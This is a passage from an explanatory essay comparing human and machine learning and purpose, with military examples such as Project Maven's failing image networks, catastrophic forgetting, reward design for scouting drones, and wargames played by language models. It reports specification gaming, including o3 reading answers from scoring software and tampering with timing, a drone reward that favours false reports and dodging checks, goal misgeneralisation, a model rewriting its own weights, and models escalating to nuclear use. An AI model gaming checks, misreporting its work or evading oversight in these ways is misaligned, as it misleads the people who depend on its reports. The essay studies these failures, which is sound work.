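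System B learns by acting. A baby learns to walk by rolling, crawling, pulling herself up and falling over until something works, not by copying adults. The machine version is reinforcement learning, which searches for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected total reward. It can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it often takes an enormous number of attempts, and an army cannot let a drone crash a million times while it learns to land. Somebody also has to write the reward function before training starts.

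Learning by watching and learning by acting can help each other. Watching gives a learner a world model in which to test actions before taking them, and a wrong prediction can serve as a reward for exploring further. Acting lets the learner make more useful observations, as when a child turns a toy round to see the back. Imitation requires both, because a toddler who sees an adult open a box has to work out what the adult did, adapt it to shorter arms, and practise. Robot makers often avoid the need to adapt human movements by having a person steer the robot by remote control to produce the examples, but this limits how many skills they can add.

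System M controls which of the other two systems is running and what data it receives, but never handles the pictures or movements directly. It monitors a few simple signals, such as uncertainty, prediction error or remaining energy, and opens or closes data paths accordingly. The brain does something similar in sleep, when it shuts off most movement and sensation and replays memories. In the scouting drone, high uncertainty about a shape under some trees could cause System M to make the drone photograph it from another side, store the new pictures, and train System A on them after landing.

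Dupoux and colleagues would fix System M at the machine's "birth" and use simulated evolution to find a good one. If φ stands for the machine's genes, then

A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

The genes set the starting state of all three systems. A and B then change with experience, while M stays fixed. An outer loop searches for the φ that produces the best score over a whole life. Each simulated life gives the loop only one data point, so it would need millions of simulated lives. For now, Dupoux and colleagues offer only a blueprint.

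At present people do System M's job, and Maven shows how messy that can be. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026), told The Wire China that the team first had volunteers from the armed services label imagery, but their work was inconsistent and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. Commercial firms then did the labelling, with mixed results, and the agency that oversees part of the programme now has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone. When the team wanted to build a submarine-hunting algorithm, it found that the navy's patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission, according to *Point, click, destroy*. The crews presumably remembered something of those missions, but there was no data left to train a network.

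### Could the basic step be the same?

People and networks might still learn by a similar basic step. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Rothschild (2026) calls AI systems "a natural provisional model" of human learning. He thinks it reasonable to ask what would follow if people learned as machines do, since machines now learn recognisably similar tasks and nobody has a well-developed theory of the mechanisms by which people learn to speak or recognise objects.

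On Rothschild's account, most modern AI systems learn as the drone's network does, by small corrections to their weights. What varies is where the right answer comes from. A language model can take it from the next word of the text. An image generator trains on pictures to which engineers have added noise, and has to predict the noise. In chess the only feedback is a win or a loss at the end, so the system learns to predict how promising each position is, and uses its later prediction to correct its earlier one. The size of the correction depends on the error

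δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the estimated value of the present position, V(s′) that of the next one, r any reward in between, and γ the discount factor. Say a position that the system rated 0.6 leads to one that it rates 0.8, with no reward yet and γ so close to 1 that it makes no difference. Then δ is 0.2, and the estimate for the earlier position goes up. Dopamine signals in the brains of mammals closely track an error of this kind, which is perhaps the best biological evidence on Rothschild's side.

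Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that supervised learning, in which a learner receives the right answers, does not happen in nature. Rothschild replies that an animal may not need a teacher, because what it experiences next can provide the answers. But Rothschild concedes that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters, use learning algorithms with no known counterpart in the brain, and fail in ways that people do not. The success of one general learning rule also does not show how much structure children are born with.

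Rothschild's claims are compatible with those of Dupoux and colleagues, because Rothschild writes about how a learner corrects an error, while Dupoux and colleagues write about who supplies the data and whether learning continues in use. Two learners could correct their errors by the same rule even if one of them stopped learning once it was deployed.

### How new training overwrites old skills

Engineers have good reason to stop the learning at that point, because new training can destroy abilities the network already has. Researchers described this problem in 1989 and now call it catastrophic forgetting.

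A toy network with a single input shows how learning a new task can erase an old one. The input g is 1 if a patch of the picture is green and 0 if it is not, and the network reports a vehicle whenever w × g + b is above zero. In the desert, the vehicles are olive green and the sand is not, so training might settle on w = 2 and b = −1. A vehicle then scores 1 and sand scores −1. Suppose the army then moves to a jungle, where the foliage is green and the enemy's vehicles are grey. Training on jungle pictures alone could change the values to w = −2 and b = 1, which give the right answer for every jungle picture. If the army returns to the desert, however, the network will miss every olive vehicle and report sand as vehicles.

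The training reduced the error on the pictures it used, but these included no desert pictures, so it did not correct for errors on those. Real networks have millions or billions of weights and need not fail so completely, but they often use the same weights for old and new tasks. A real network trained on both sets together could also rely on a feature that works in both places, such as the outline of a vehicle.

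*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) measured forgetting in a language model with two billion weights that turned plain-language instructions into settings for a computing platform. The researchers trained it in stages, one kind of task at a time. On one series of tasks, its average gap after the last stage was 0.51 to 0.53, where lower is better. Copying the label of the most similar training example, without training the model at all, did better, at 0.41. When the researchers mixed old examples into each new stage, the model forgot very little, and its results came within 0.05 of those from training on everything at once.

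This remedy, replay, works only if somebody has kept the old data, which an aircraft that wipes its drives has not. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, survey the alternatives. Some methods give each new task its own part of the network. Others penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, so that training minimises

error on the new pictures + λ Σ importanceᵢ × (new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

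A large λ protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn, and all these methods face some form of this trade-off. Training a model on its own attempts, as reinforcement learning does, tends to erase less of what it already learned than training it on answers from another source.

Some of the losses that Hou and colleagues describe are less permanent than they look, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. Other losses are more worrying. In one set of tests, training language models on new tasks weakened both their general ability and the effects of their safety training. An army that trains a system on a new vehicle could similarly weaken a restriction it did not intend to change.

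People forget too, but a scout who spends a winter learning what tanks look like in snow can normally still recognise one on sand. The replay of memories during sleep may partly explain this.

### What machines now learn in service

When Dupoux and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that models in service learn "essentially nothing", they were right about the weights of nearly all of them. An ordinary image network classifies its millionth picture with the same weights as its first. But a system can also store what it learns outside its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes learning in general as an update

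(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

in which an experience e may change the weights θ, a store of notes and other saved material s, or both.

A language model can learn within a task from what is in its input. If a user shows it five reports in a unit's house style, it can write a sixth in the same style, but it loses the examples when the conversation ends. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, keep what they learn by writing down lessons and procedures and loading them later.

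*Continual Learning Exam* tests how well AI agents learn when their weights stay frozen but their notes carry over from job to job. It consists of 120 professional jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one job, an engineer maintains an ageing processor design. The assignments include listing the bug fixes that affect the design, using that list to diagnose a faulty counter, and adapting one of the fixes to the old design. The best agent, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the jobs. When agents could see which category of requirement they had failed and try once more, the median gain was 5.3 percentage points.

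An assignment fails if it misses any item on a checklist, and one failure ends the job, so the remaining assignments count as failed too. The score also doesn't separate the ability to learn from the ability to do the work at all. Even so, an agent that finishes 28 of 120 five-part jobs with frozen weights is doing a good deal more than a model that starts afresh each time, though it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from its notes.

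Some recent work changes the weights themselves. In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues gave a language model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its own graded answers to mathematics problems. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model identified an internal pattern that distinguished the answers it had finished from those it had run out of room to finish, and weakened that pattern. It then scored 6.6 percentage points higher on 490 problems it had never seen, or about 32 more correct answers. The edit may have helped the model finish more answers rather than improved its mathematics, and somebody else had supplied the grades. But the model chose and made the change itself, which engineers have usually had to do. The researchers also had a model repair a damaged version of itself, and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*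 (Downes, 2026) notes that larger models were better at self-repair.

Letting a system learn in service again raises the problem of who chooses what it learns from. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of small language models that learn from their users' feedback, describes two known dangers. Training hard on a proxy for what people want eventually makes the real result worse, and a model that trains on its own output can deteriorate over generations. A drone that learned from every mission would also learn from every decoy it mistook for a real target, unless it received feedback that it had been wrong.

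Dupoux and colleagues called early work on learning during use "minor variations over an overall rigid system". That description now seems too dismissive of agents that keep notes, but it still fits image networks like Maven's, which engineers have to update by gathering new pictures, labelling them and delivering a new version.

### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

Maven began in 2017 with drone video, much of it from the Middle East, Afghanistan and Somalia. Its first networks performed poorly even in these places. In Somalia, more than half of their detections were wrong, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. *Point, click, destroy* mentions that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses.

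Object-recognition models improved, but they did worse when the surroundings changed. *Point, click, destroy*, drawing on Manson's book, says that models' success rates fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that the figure was 30 per cent "or lower", and that the objects were different as well as the background. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The networks could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell intact tanks from tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage after a strike.

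The published accounts do not define success for these numbers. The 70 per cent could be the share of real objects that the software found, in which case it missed 30 in every 100, or the share of its detections that were correct, in which case 30 in every 100 were false alarms and the number of missed objects is unknown. The accounts also don't give the number of images behind each score. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but the choice of measure alone would be hard to accept as an explanation for a fall from 70 to 30 per cent, and the same thing happened in two very different places.

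The repair in Ukraine was quick by military standards. US forces collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how US forces called Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for better algorithms, which the companies retrained overnight. Scores began to recover, though Manson stresses that this took time. By May 2022, Kraus writes, a US Army corps was frequently passing "points of interest" found with Maven to the Ukrainians, with 267 on its busiest day. But long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

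There is less evidence from later years. From 2023 the US military collected many images of Chinese vessels, and it eventually showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy at sea was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray can interrupt the tracking. She told Bateman that attempts to put automatic target recognition on drones had not succeeded either. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a system with perhaps 80,000 users, in which analysts review the labels the software suggests, but gives no accuracy figures.

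Maven's older scores may not hold for its current networks, because the best vision models now handle strange distortions at least as well as people do. But good results on distorted photographs of everyday things don't show that a network can recognise a snow-covered tank with no turret, since the object itself has changed as well as the image.

### What retraining repairs

A system's accuracy in use is an average over the conditions it meets,

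accuracy = Σ p_c × a_c

where p_c is the share of its work that falls in condition c and a_c is its accuracy there. Take a system that is right 70 per cent of the time in desert and 20 per cent in snow, and does half its work in each. Its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. Engineers gather pictures of snow, retrain it, and raise the figure for snow to 70 per cent, so the overall figure is now 70 per cent as well, provided they have kept enough desert pictures to prevent overwriting. Then the front moves, and 40 per cent of the work is among burnt-out buildings, which nobody has photographed. The overall accuracy is now 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × a, where a is the unknown accuracy among the ruins, so it could be anything from 42 to 82 per cent. The work on snow was worthwhile, but it hardly narrows that range.

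Even the repaired condition may be less reliable than it looks, because a network trained on many pictures of tanks in a column could use the road or the spacing between tanks as a shortcut and do badly on a single tank in a wood.

A scout who meets snow for the first time can at least notice that she is unsure and move closer or ask somebody. Dupoux and colleagues list the ability to sense one's own performance among those that current AI lacks. Without it, a system may miss several tanks in a row before anyone notices a new gap in what it has learned.

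Armed forces are trying to retrain their systems faster. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the US Navy and Lockheed Martin demonstrated a "rapidly retrainable" sonar system for finding submarines. Faster retraining shortens the period in which a system performs badly, but the old version still encounters the new conditions first. Manson worries that this period could fall in the opening days of a war, when an army would most want the system's help.

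According to Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven until 2021, argued that the only way to improve AI was to get it onto the battlefield before it was ready or reliable. He had a point, because the pictures a network needs often exist only where there is fighting. But the first people to work with it, or to be watched by its cameras, then suffer the consequences of its mistakes. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a more cautious cycle. Engineers record successes, failures and human takeovers, update the model away from the field, check it on both old and new tasks, and release it only if it passes. Each release is a changed system and needs its own testing.

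People's skills do not fully transfer to a new place either. An analyst who had just switched from Afghanistan to the Philippines would probably have made more mistakes at first, but the size of the increase is unknown because Maven's team had no human baseline.

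## How does a machine pursue a goal, and how does that differ from human purpose?

A scout has to recognise tanks in any season and decide what to do about them, and it helps that she knows why her commander wants them found. A machine usually has a number instead, which training or planning makes as large as possible. This works well as long as actions that raise the number also serve the commander's purpose. When they don't, the machine may go on raising the number as skilfully as before.

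### Purpose as feedback

In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, the mathematician Norbert Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who was in charge of American war research. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) describes the device Wiener worked on over the next few years to help anti-aircraft gunners. An aircraft flying at 100 metres a second covers a kilometre in the ten seconds that a shell might take to reach it, so the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be. Wiener's predictor calculated that position from the aircraft's tracked path. Its success depended partly on his assumptions about the pilot, because no such calculation works against a pilot who swerves at random.

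The project led to a short essay that helped found cybernetics, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered which machines have a purpose built into them. They argued that a clock has none, even though its designer had one, because its hands are not moving toward any particular final position. A gun has none either, since somebody can fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does have one, because its remaining error controls where it goes next. Engineers call this negative feedback. If the target is ten degrees to the left, the torpedo turns left, and it turns less sharply as the error shrinks.

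Rosenblueth and colleagues applied the same account to people. A machine that corrects its course too strongly overshoots, corrects back even more strongly, and swings wider each time until it misses. Something very similar happens when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, lift a glass of water: the hand swings wider and wider as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers concluded that machines and living things show the same broad classes of behaviour, although they differ greatly inside.

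On this account, something acts with purpose if an observer can interpret its behaviour as directed at a goal. The observer can easily pick the wrong goal. In 1943 German torpedoes began to home on the sound of ships' propellers, and Allied ships drew them away by towing noise-makers. Anyone who had watched these torpedoes only in trials against ordinary ships might have thought that their goal was to reach a ship, although they were steering towards the noise.

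Feedback also leaves a good deal of human purpose unexplained. It needs a signal from the goal, but a scout can spend a day searching for a tank that left the valley yesterday. She keeps searching because she believes the tank is still there, and a message from headquarters can end the search by changing that belief.

### A torpedo, a trained drone and a scout

The torpedo's goal is in its wiring. An engineer who reads the circuit diagram can tell what it will chase.

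A drone's goal is harder to identify if the drone learned its policy through long trial and error. During training, an algorithm adjusts the drone's weights towards actions that the reward function scores highly. In the field, the drone usually receives no rewards but keeps the habits they produced, and engineers cannot tell from its weights what those habits are for. Drones that search through possible flight paths in the air are a partial exception, because they use an objective function that engineers can inspect.

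The scout can say what she is trying to do and can stop for a reason. If she is looking for tanks so that a convoy can avoid them, and then hears that the convoy isn't coming, she asks for new orders. The drone would carry on unless an engineer had planned for a cancelled convoy. Plenty of human behaviour doesn't involve such reasoning. A soldier who ducks at a bang is acting more like the torpedo than the scout, but the same soldier can also question an aim and drop it.

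### A reward that favours false reports

A training algorithm searches for the policy π with the highest J(π), the average total of points over a whole mission, with later points counting for less. People choose the reward function r and the discount factor γ, and a small mistake in either can produce a machine that behaves in ways they didn't want.

If each step lasts one minute and γ is 0.9, ten points that the drone will earn ten minutes from now count as 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5. If γ is 0.99, they count as about 9. A drone trained with γ at 0.9 will therefore tend to prefer quick points to careful work, even without an instruction to work fast.

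Mistakes in r can do more damage. Suppose the scouting drone again earns 10 points for each correct report and loses 5 for each false one. It has an hour, and one in five of the shapes it notices is really an armoured vehicle. A careful policy circles each shape until it is certain, which takes four minutes, and reports only real vehicles. A hasty policy reports every shape at once, at a rate of one a minute. (Flying time costs both policies the same, so it makes no difference here.)

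Headquarters can check only one report in five, and the scoring program counts every unchecked report as correct. A false report therefore earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 points on average.

| | Careful policy | Hasty policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes covered in an hour | 15 | 60 |
| Correct reports | 3 | 12 |
| False reports | 0 | 48 |
| Score if headquarters checks every report | 30 | −120 |
| Average score if it checks one in five | 30 | 456 |

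Training would produce the hasty drone. The army could raise the penalty for a detected false report from 5 points to 50, which would make a false report worth −2 points on average and lower the hasty policy's score to 24, just below the careful policy's. But a drone that could learn which reports get checked would outscore both, for example by reporting freely in valleys that no patrol visits.

The hasty drone also finds four times as many real vehicles. An army that has plenty of analysts and is very worried about missing a tank might want it. A human scout can ask which kind of mistake matters more that day, but the drone's designers have to decide this before it takes off, when they set its reward function.

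### Specification gaming

In specification gaming, a machine meets the objective as stated but not as intended. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described the best-known case in 2016, an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for finishing it, but Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would mean good racing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly, while it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

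Language-model agents do this too. In 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's o3, a model since replaced by newer ones. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, but it searched the scoring software for the already computed answer, returned it, and interfered with the timing. On one set of research tasks, it cheated in about 30 per cent of attempts. When METR asked whether this was what the user had wanted, o3 answered that it was not.

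*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that training on people's feedback may encourage such behaviour, because it can reward work that only looks correct. One remedy is to score each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. This helps in mathematics, where a checker can judge a step on its own. There is no comparable evidence that it would catch an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

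A much-repeated military example of a badly written reward comes from a thought experiment. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing at the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator withheld permission to strike, the drone killed the operator. When it began to lose points for that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. Many newspapers reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then explained that he had misspoken and that the air force had never run one. The story illustrates the problem quite well, but it is not evidence of what a real system would do.

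### Goal misgeneralisation

A system trained with a correct reward function can still learn the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skill in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard demonstration, using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The reward correctly came only from the coin, but in every training level the coin was at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They counted these runs separately from those in which the agent died or got stuck, which were failures of skill.

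A tester who looked only at the score could miss this. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end still got the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, presumably because the coin often lies on the way, so the score is weak evidence that the trained agent was after the coin. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

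"Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same points throughout training, so training could not favour one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. The mud around the army's tanks was a similar shortcut, but it affected what the machine recognised, while this one affects what the machine pursues. More varied training helps here too. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to fetch them from anywhere in the level.

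A scouting drone could learn the wrong goal if all the vehicles in its training were on or near roads, because following roads would earn the same reward as finding vehicles. Over open steppe, it might follow the only track perfectly and report nothing, even if there were tanks elsewhere. Headquarters would not know whether the drone had failed to recognise the tanks or had never searched for them, so testers need to distinguish between these two failures.

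*Institutional AI* (2026) describes further cases. In one game, agents used keys to open chests, and during training there were always twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use. Gopher, an early large language model, had learned to request missing values before working out a sum, and it output a question even when no values were missing. Ideally, designers could predict such behaviour from how they trained a system. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a forecasting problem, with over 100 ways of training an agent and more than 250 unfamiliar environments to test each one in.

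Newer language-model agents hold to their goals fairly well, but another agent's mistakes can lead them astray. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent models in a simulated stock market, under pressure to abandon the goal they had been given, and most kept to it. But when a model took over from a weaker agent that had already strayed, and could see the record of that agent's work, it often strayed too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A human officer who relieves a colleague can make the same mistake, but would normally read the orders as well as the colleague's log.

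### What a soldier reads into an order

In many armies, an order includes the commander's intent, a sentence or two on what the operation is for, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan breaks down. Suppose a scout is ordered to report every armoured vehicle in a valley so that the brigade can cross it unseen at dawn. She won't fire a flare to see better or report the old tank on a plinth in the village square. If she finds no vehicles but a collapsed bridge, she will report the bridge. Her orders include none of this, and nobody could have written all of it down. She knows it from training, experience, and sharing most of her commander's interests, including staying alive.

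A drone with a reward function has only the limits that somebody wrote into the function or that happened to matter in training. Language models have an advantage because they have learned from an enormous amount of text what people mean by their requests. A current model could probably list the flare, the plinth and the bridge. But o3's answer to METR suggests that a model can describe what its user wants and still do something else, so a machine that correctly explains the commander's intent may not act on it.

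People game targets as well. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used counts of enemy dead to measure progress. Headquarters could rarely check the counts, and units had good reason to exaggerate them. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed his fellow generals in 1974, about three in five of those who replied thought the counts were often inflated. The hasty drone does much the same thing, so understanding the commander's intent does not guarantee honest reporting. Some officers presumably counted honestly, though, whereas drones with the same policy would all inflate their reports.

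### Language models in simulated crises

Armies and governments practise this kind of judgement in wargames, exercises in which players act for one side in an invented conflict. Researchers have given similar games to language models, and a few have compared the models' decisions with people's.

The best comparison of language models with experts is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), though the models it tested are now several generations old. In the study, 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds formed 48 teams and played through a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The teams advised a US president whose priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to an aircraft carrier and its escorts, and avoid escalation with China. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, each simulating whole teams. How often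 GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from the experts for 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were less like the experts.

The simulated team members made short statements and hardly ever disagreed. Describing them all as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change what the team did. But when the researchers added the president's ranked priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 opened fire on Chinese vessels more often, although one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. It may have put American lives first, as the ranking required. The experts were always given the priorities, so it is unknown whether adding them would have shifted the experts' choices in the same direction.

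Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six newer models, but compared them with American MBA students. In four simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire, the models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Picking at random from the three to six options in each choice would produce agreement of about 17 to 33 per cent, so the second-round results are no better than chance. However, only one group of students played each country or organisation, and a second group might have disagreed with the first as much as the models did.

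*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, in 21 games with no human players. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then chose from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a player's move with a more forceful one to imitate accidents.

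In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and used nuclear weapons in every one. Payne hypothesises that training on human ratings made the model reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so the deadline's effect is hard to separate from the scenario's, and Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested, which is a problem for testing in general.

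Researchers disagree about where the escalation comes from. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, by the nuclear wargame specialists Panda and Reddie (2026), points to the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war.

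League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the objective a player is given. In their game, two nuclear powers in a border dispute avoided war when they set their own agendas, and again when one of them, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson do not claim to have settled the question, because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their moves freely, whereas Payne's chose from a list.

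Payne's rules partly support their suspicion. Each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more forceful action, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalating could therefore help a player win, and the number of dead did not count towards victory. But GPT-5.2 mostly held back under the same rules when it had no deadline, so the rules alone cannot explain the escalation.

Models look much more restrained when they only have to recommend a single decision. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put many variations of 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and threatening to use them between 8 and 22 per cent of the time. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Payne's games lasted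 about 16 turns on average, which gives about 32 decisions per game between the two players. If players chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of their decisions, independently, 1 − 0.98³², or nearly half, of the games would include it at least once. That is still far below the 95 per cent in Payne's games, and the opponent, the deadlines and the rules may each explain part of the rest.

The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order. Only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts produced the same answer all five times, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. No experts answered the same questions, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per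 cent when advising the United States, though this may partly reflect what those countries say they would do. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in different languages and found that some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, which is harder to justify because the decision was the same.

Users can also benefit from this sensitivity. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, re-ran an earlier wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they added a short instruction to think about de-escalation before each move, the average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Making the model's answers less random reduced the score by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are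 premature, but results from one small model are weak evidence for that. Their game also does not measure, as they acknowledge, whether each nation achieved its objectives, so a player that gave in every time would score very well.

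## Should designers copy human cognition?

Copying human cognition works best when a machine has to stand in for a person, for example as an enemy pilot in a training exercise. When it only has to do a job well, some human ways of learning and organising knowledge are worth borrowing. People can learn a new type of tank from a few photographs, usually cope when it snows, and drop a goal that has stopped making sense. Machines are often weak at these things, but making them more like people does not generally make them more reliable. Designers have copied human cognition for some military purposes and avoided it for others.

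### Learning from little

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and three colleagues made the best-known case for copying human cognition. They wanted machines to learn like people. In their view, children start with a rough understanding of physical objects and of other people's goals, then build causal models that explain what they see and make new concepts by recombining parts of old ones.

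One of their examples was handwriting. Someone who sees one character from an unfamiliar alphabet can usually recognise another copy of it, and can also draw one. A program that Lake and others had published the year before treated each character as a series of pen strokes and tried to work out how somebody had drawn it. When it had to match one example to the right character out of 20, it was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for people and 8 per cent for the best ordinary deep network.

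The other example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A network that had played for the equivalent of 924 hours scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. People can also switch goals immediately, for instance by trying to get the lowest possible score. The network would have needed retraining, because it had only learned to raise the score.

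Causal knowledge would help the scouting drone with its mud problem. A human scout knows that tanks churn up mud, so she expects mud where a tank has driven off and none where a tank is standing on tarmac. A network that has learned only that mud and tanks appear together has no basis for predicting either. In a more recent plan with a similar aim, Dupoux and colleagues propose a machine that would direct its own learning, as a child does.

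Later systems have reached some of these goals without the built-in understanding that Lake and his colleagues recommended. After two hours of practice on each of 26 Atari games, a 2021 program called EfficientZero achieved a median score slightly above the human level. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, though only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. EfficientZero did learn a model of each game and use it to plan, which is one of the abilities Lake and his colleagues listed. They therefore seem to have been right about which abilities machines lacked, but less right that designers would have to build them in.

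### Teaching a network what belongs together

Designers can also copy how people organise what they know. When asked which of a fox, a starfish and a cat is the odd one out, most people choose the starfish. Most vision models choose the cat, because they give more weight to things like background colour and texture, according to *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025). The best evidence that correcting such differences makes a network more useful comes from a 2025 paper in *Nature* by a team that includes Lampinen and Greff.

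*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, a 2024 preprint by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, describes the method. Psychologists had collected millions of human odd-one-out choices, but these covered only a few thousand images, too few to retrain a large network without damaging its other skills. The researchers therefore took a strong vision model, kept its weights fixed, and trained a small addition to it until its choices resembled people's. They then used this "teacher" to judge groups of three drawn from a million other images, and retrained several other networks on its judgments.

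The largest change was on questions about broad categories. Before retraining, one standard network agreed with people on 36 per cent of these questions, hardly better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. After retraining, all the networks agreed with the majority of people on 66 to 69 per cent, slightly above the reported 62 per cent agreement among people.

The retrained networks were also unsure about more of the same things as people. For each group of three, a network's estimates of how similar the images are can be turned into three probabilities, one for each possible pair. Its uncertainty is their entropy:

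H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, H is about 0.64. If all three are equal, H is at its maximum, 1.10. Before retraining, H had almost no relation to how long people took to answer questions about broad categories, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.18. After retraining, the correlations were about 0.5.

Retraining also helped with ordinary tasks. The networks improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had to learn each category from a single labelled picture. They also did better when the test pictures showed kinds of an object that were not in the training pictures, such as cougars for a classifier trained on house cats and tigers. On a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. One network's accuracy rose 1.6-fold, which suggests that it still classified only about 25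 per cent of the pictures correctly, up from about 16 per cent.

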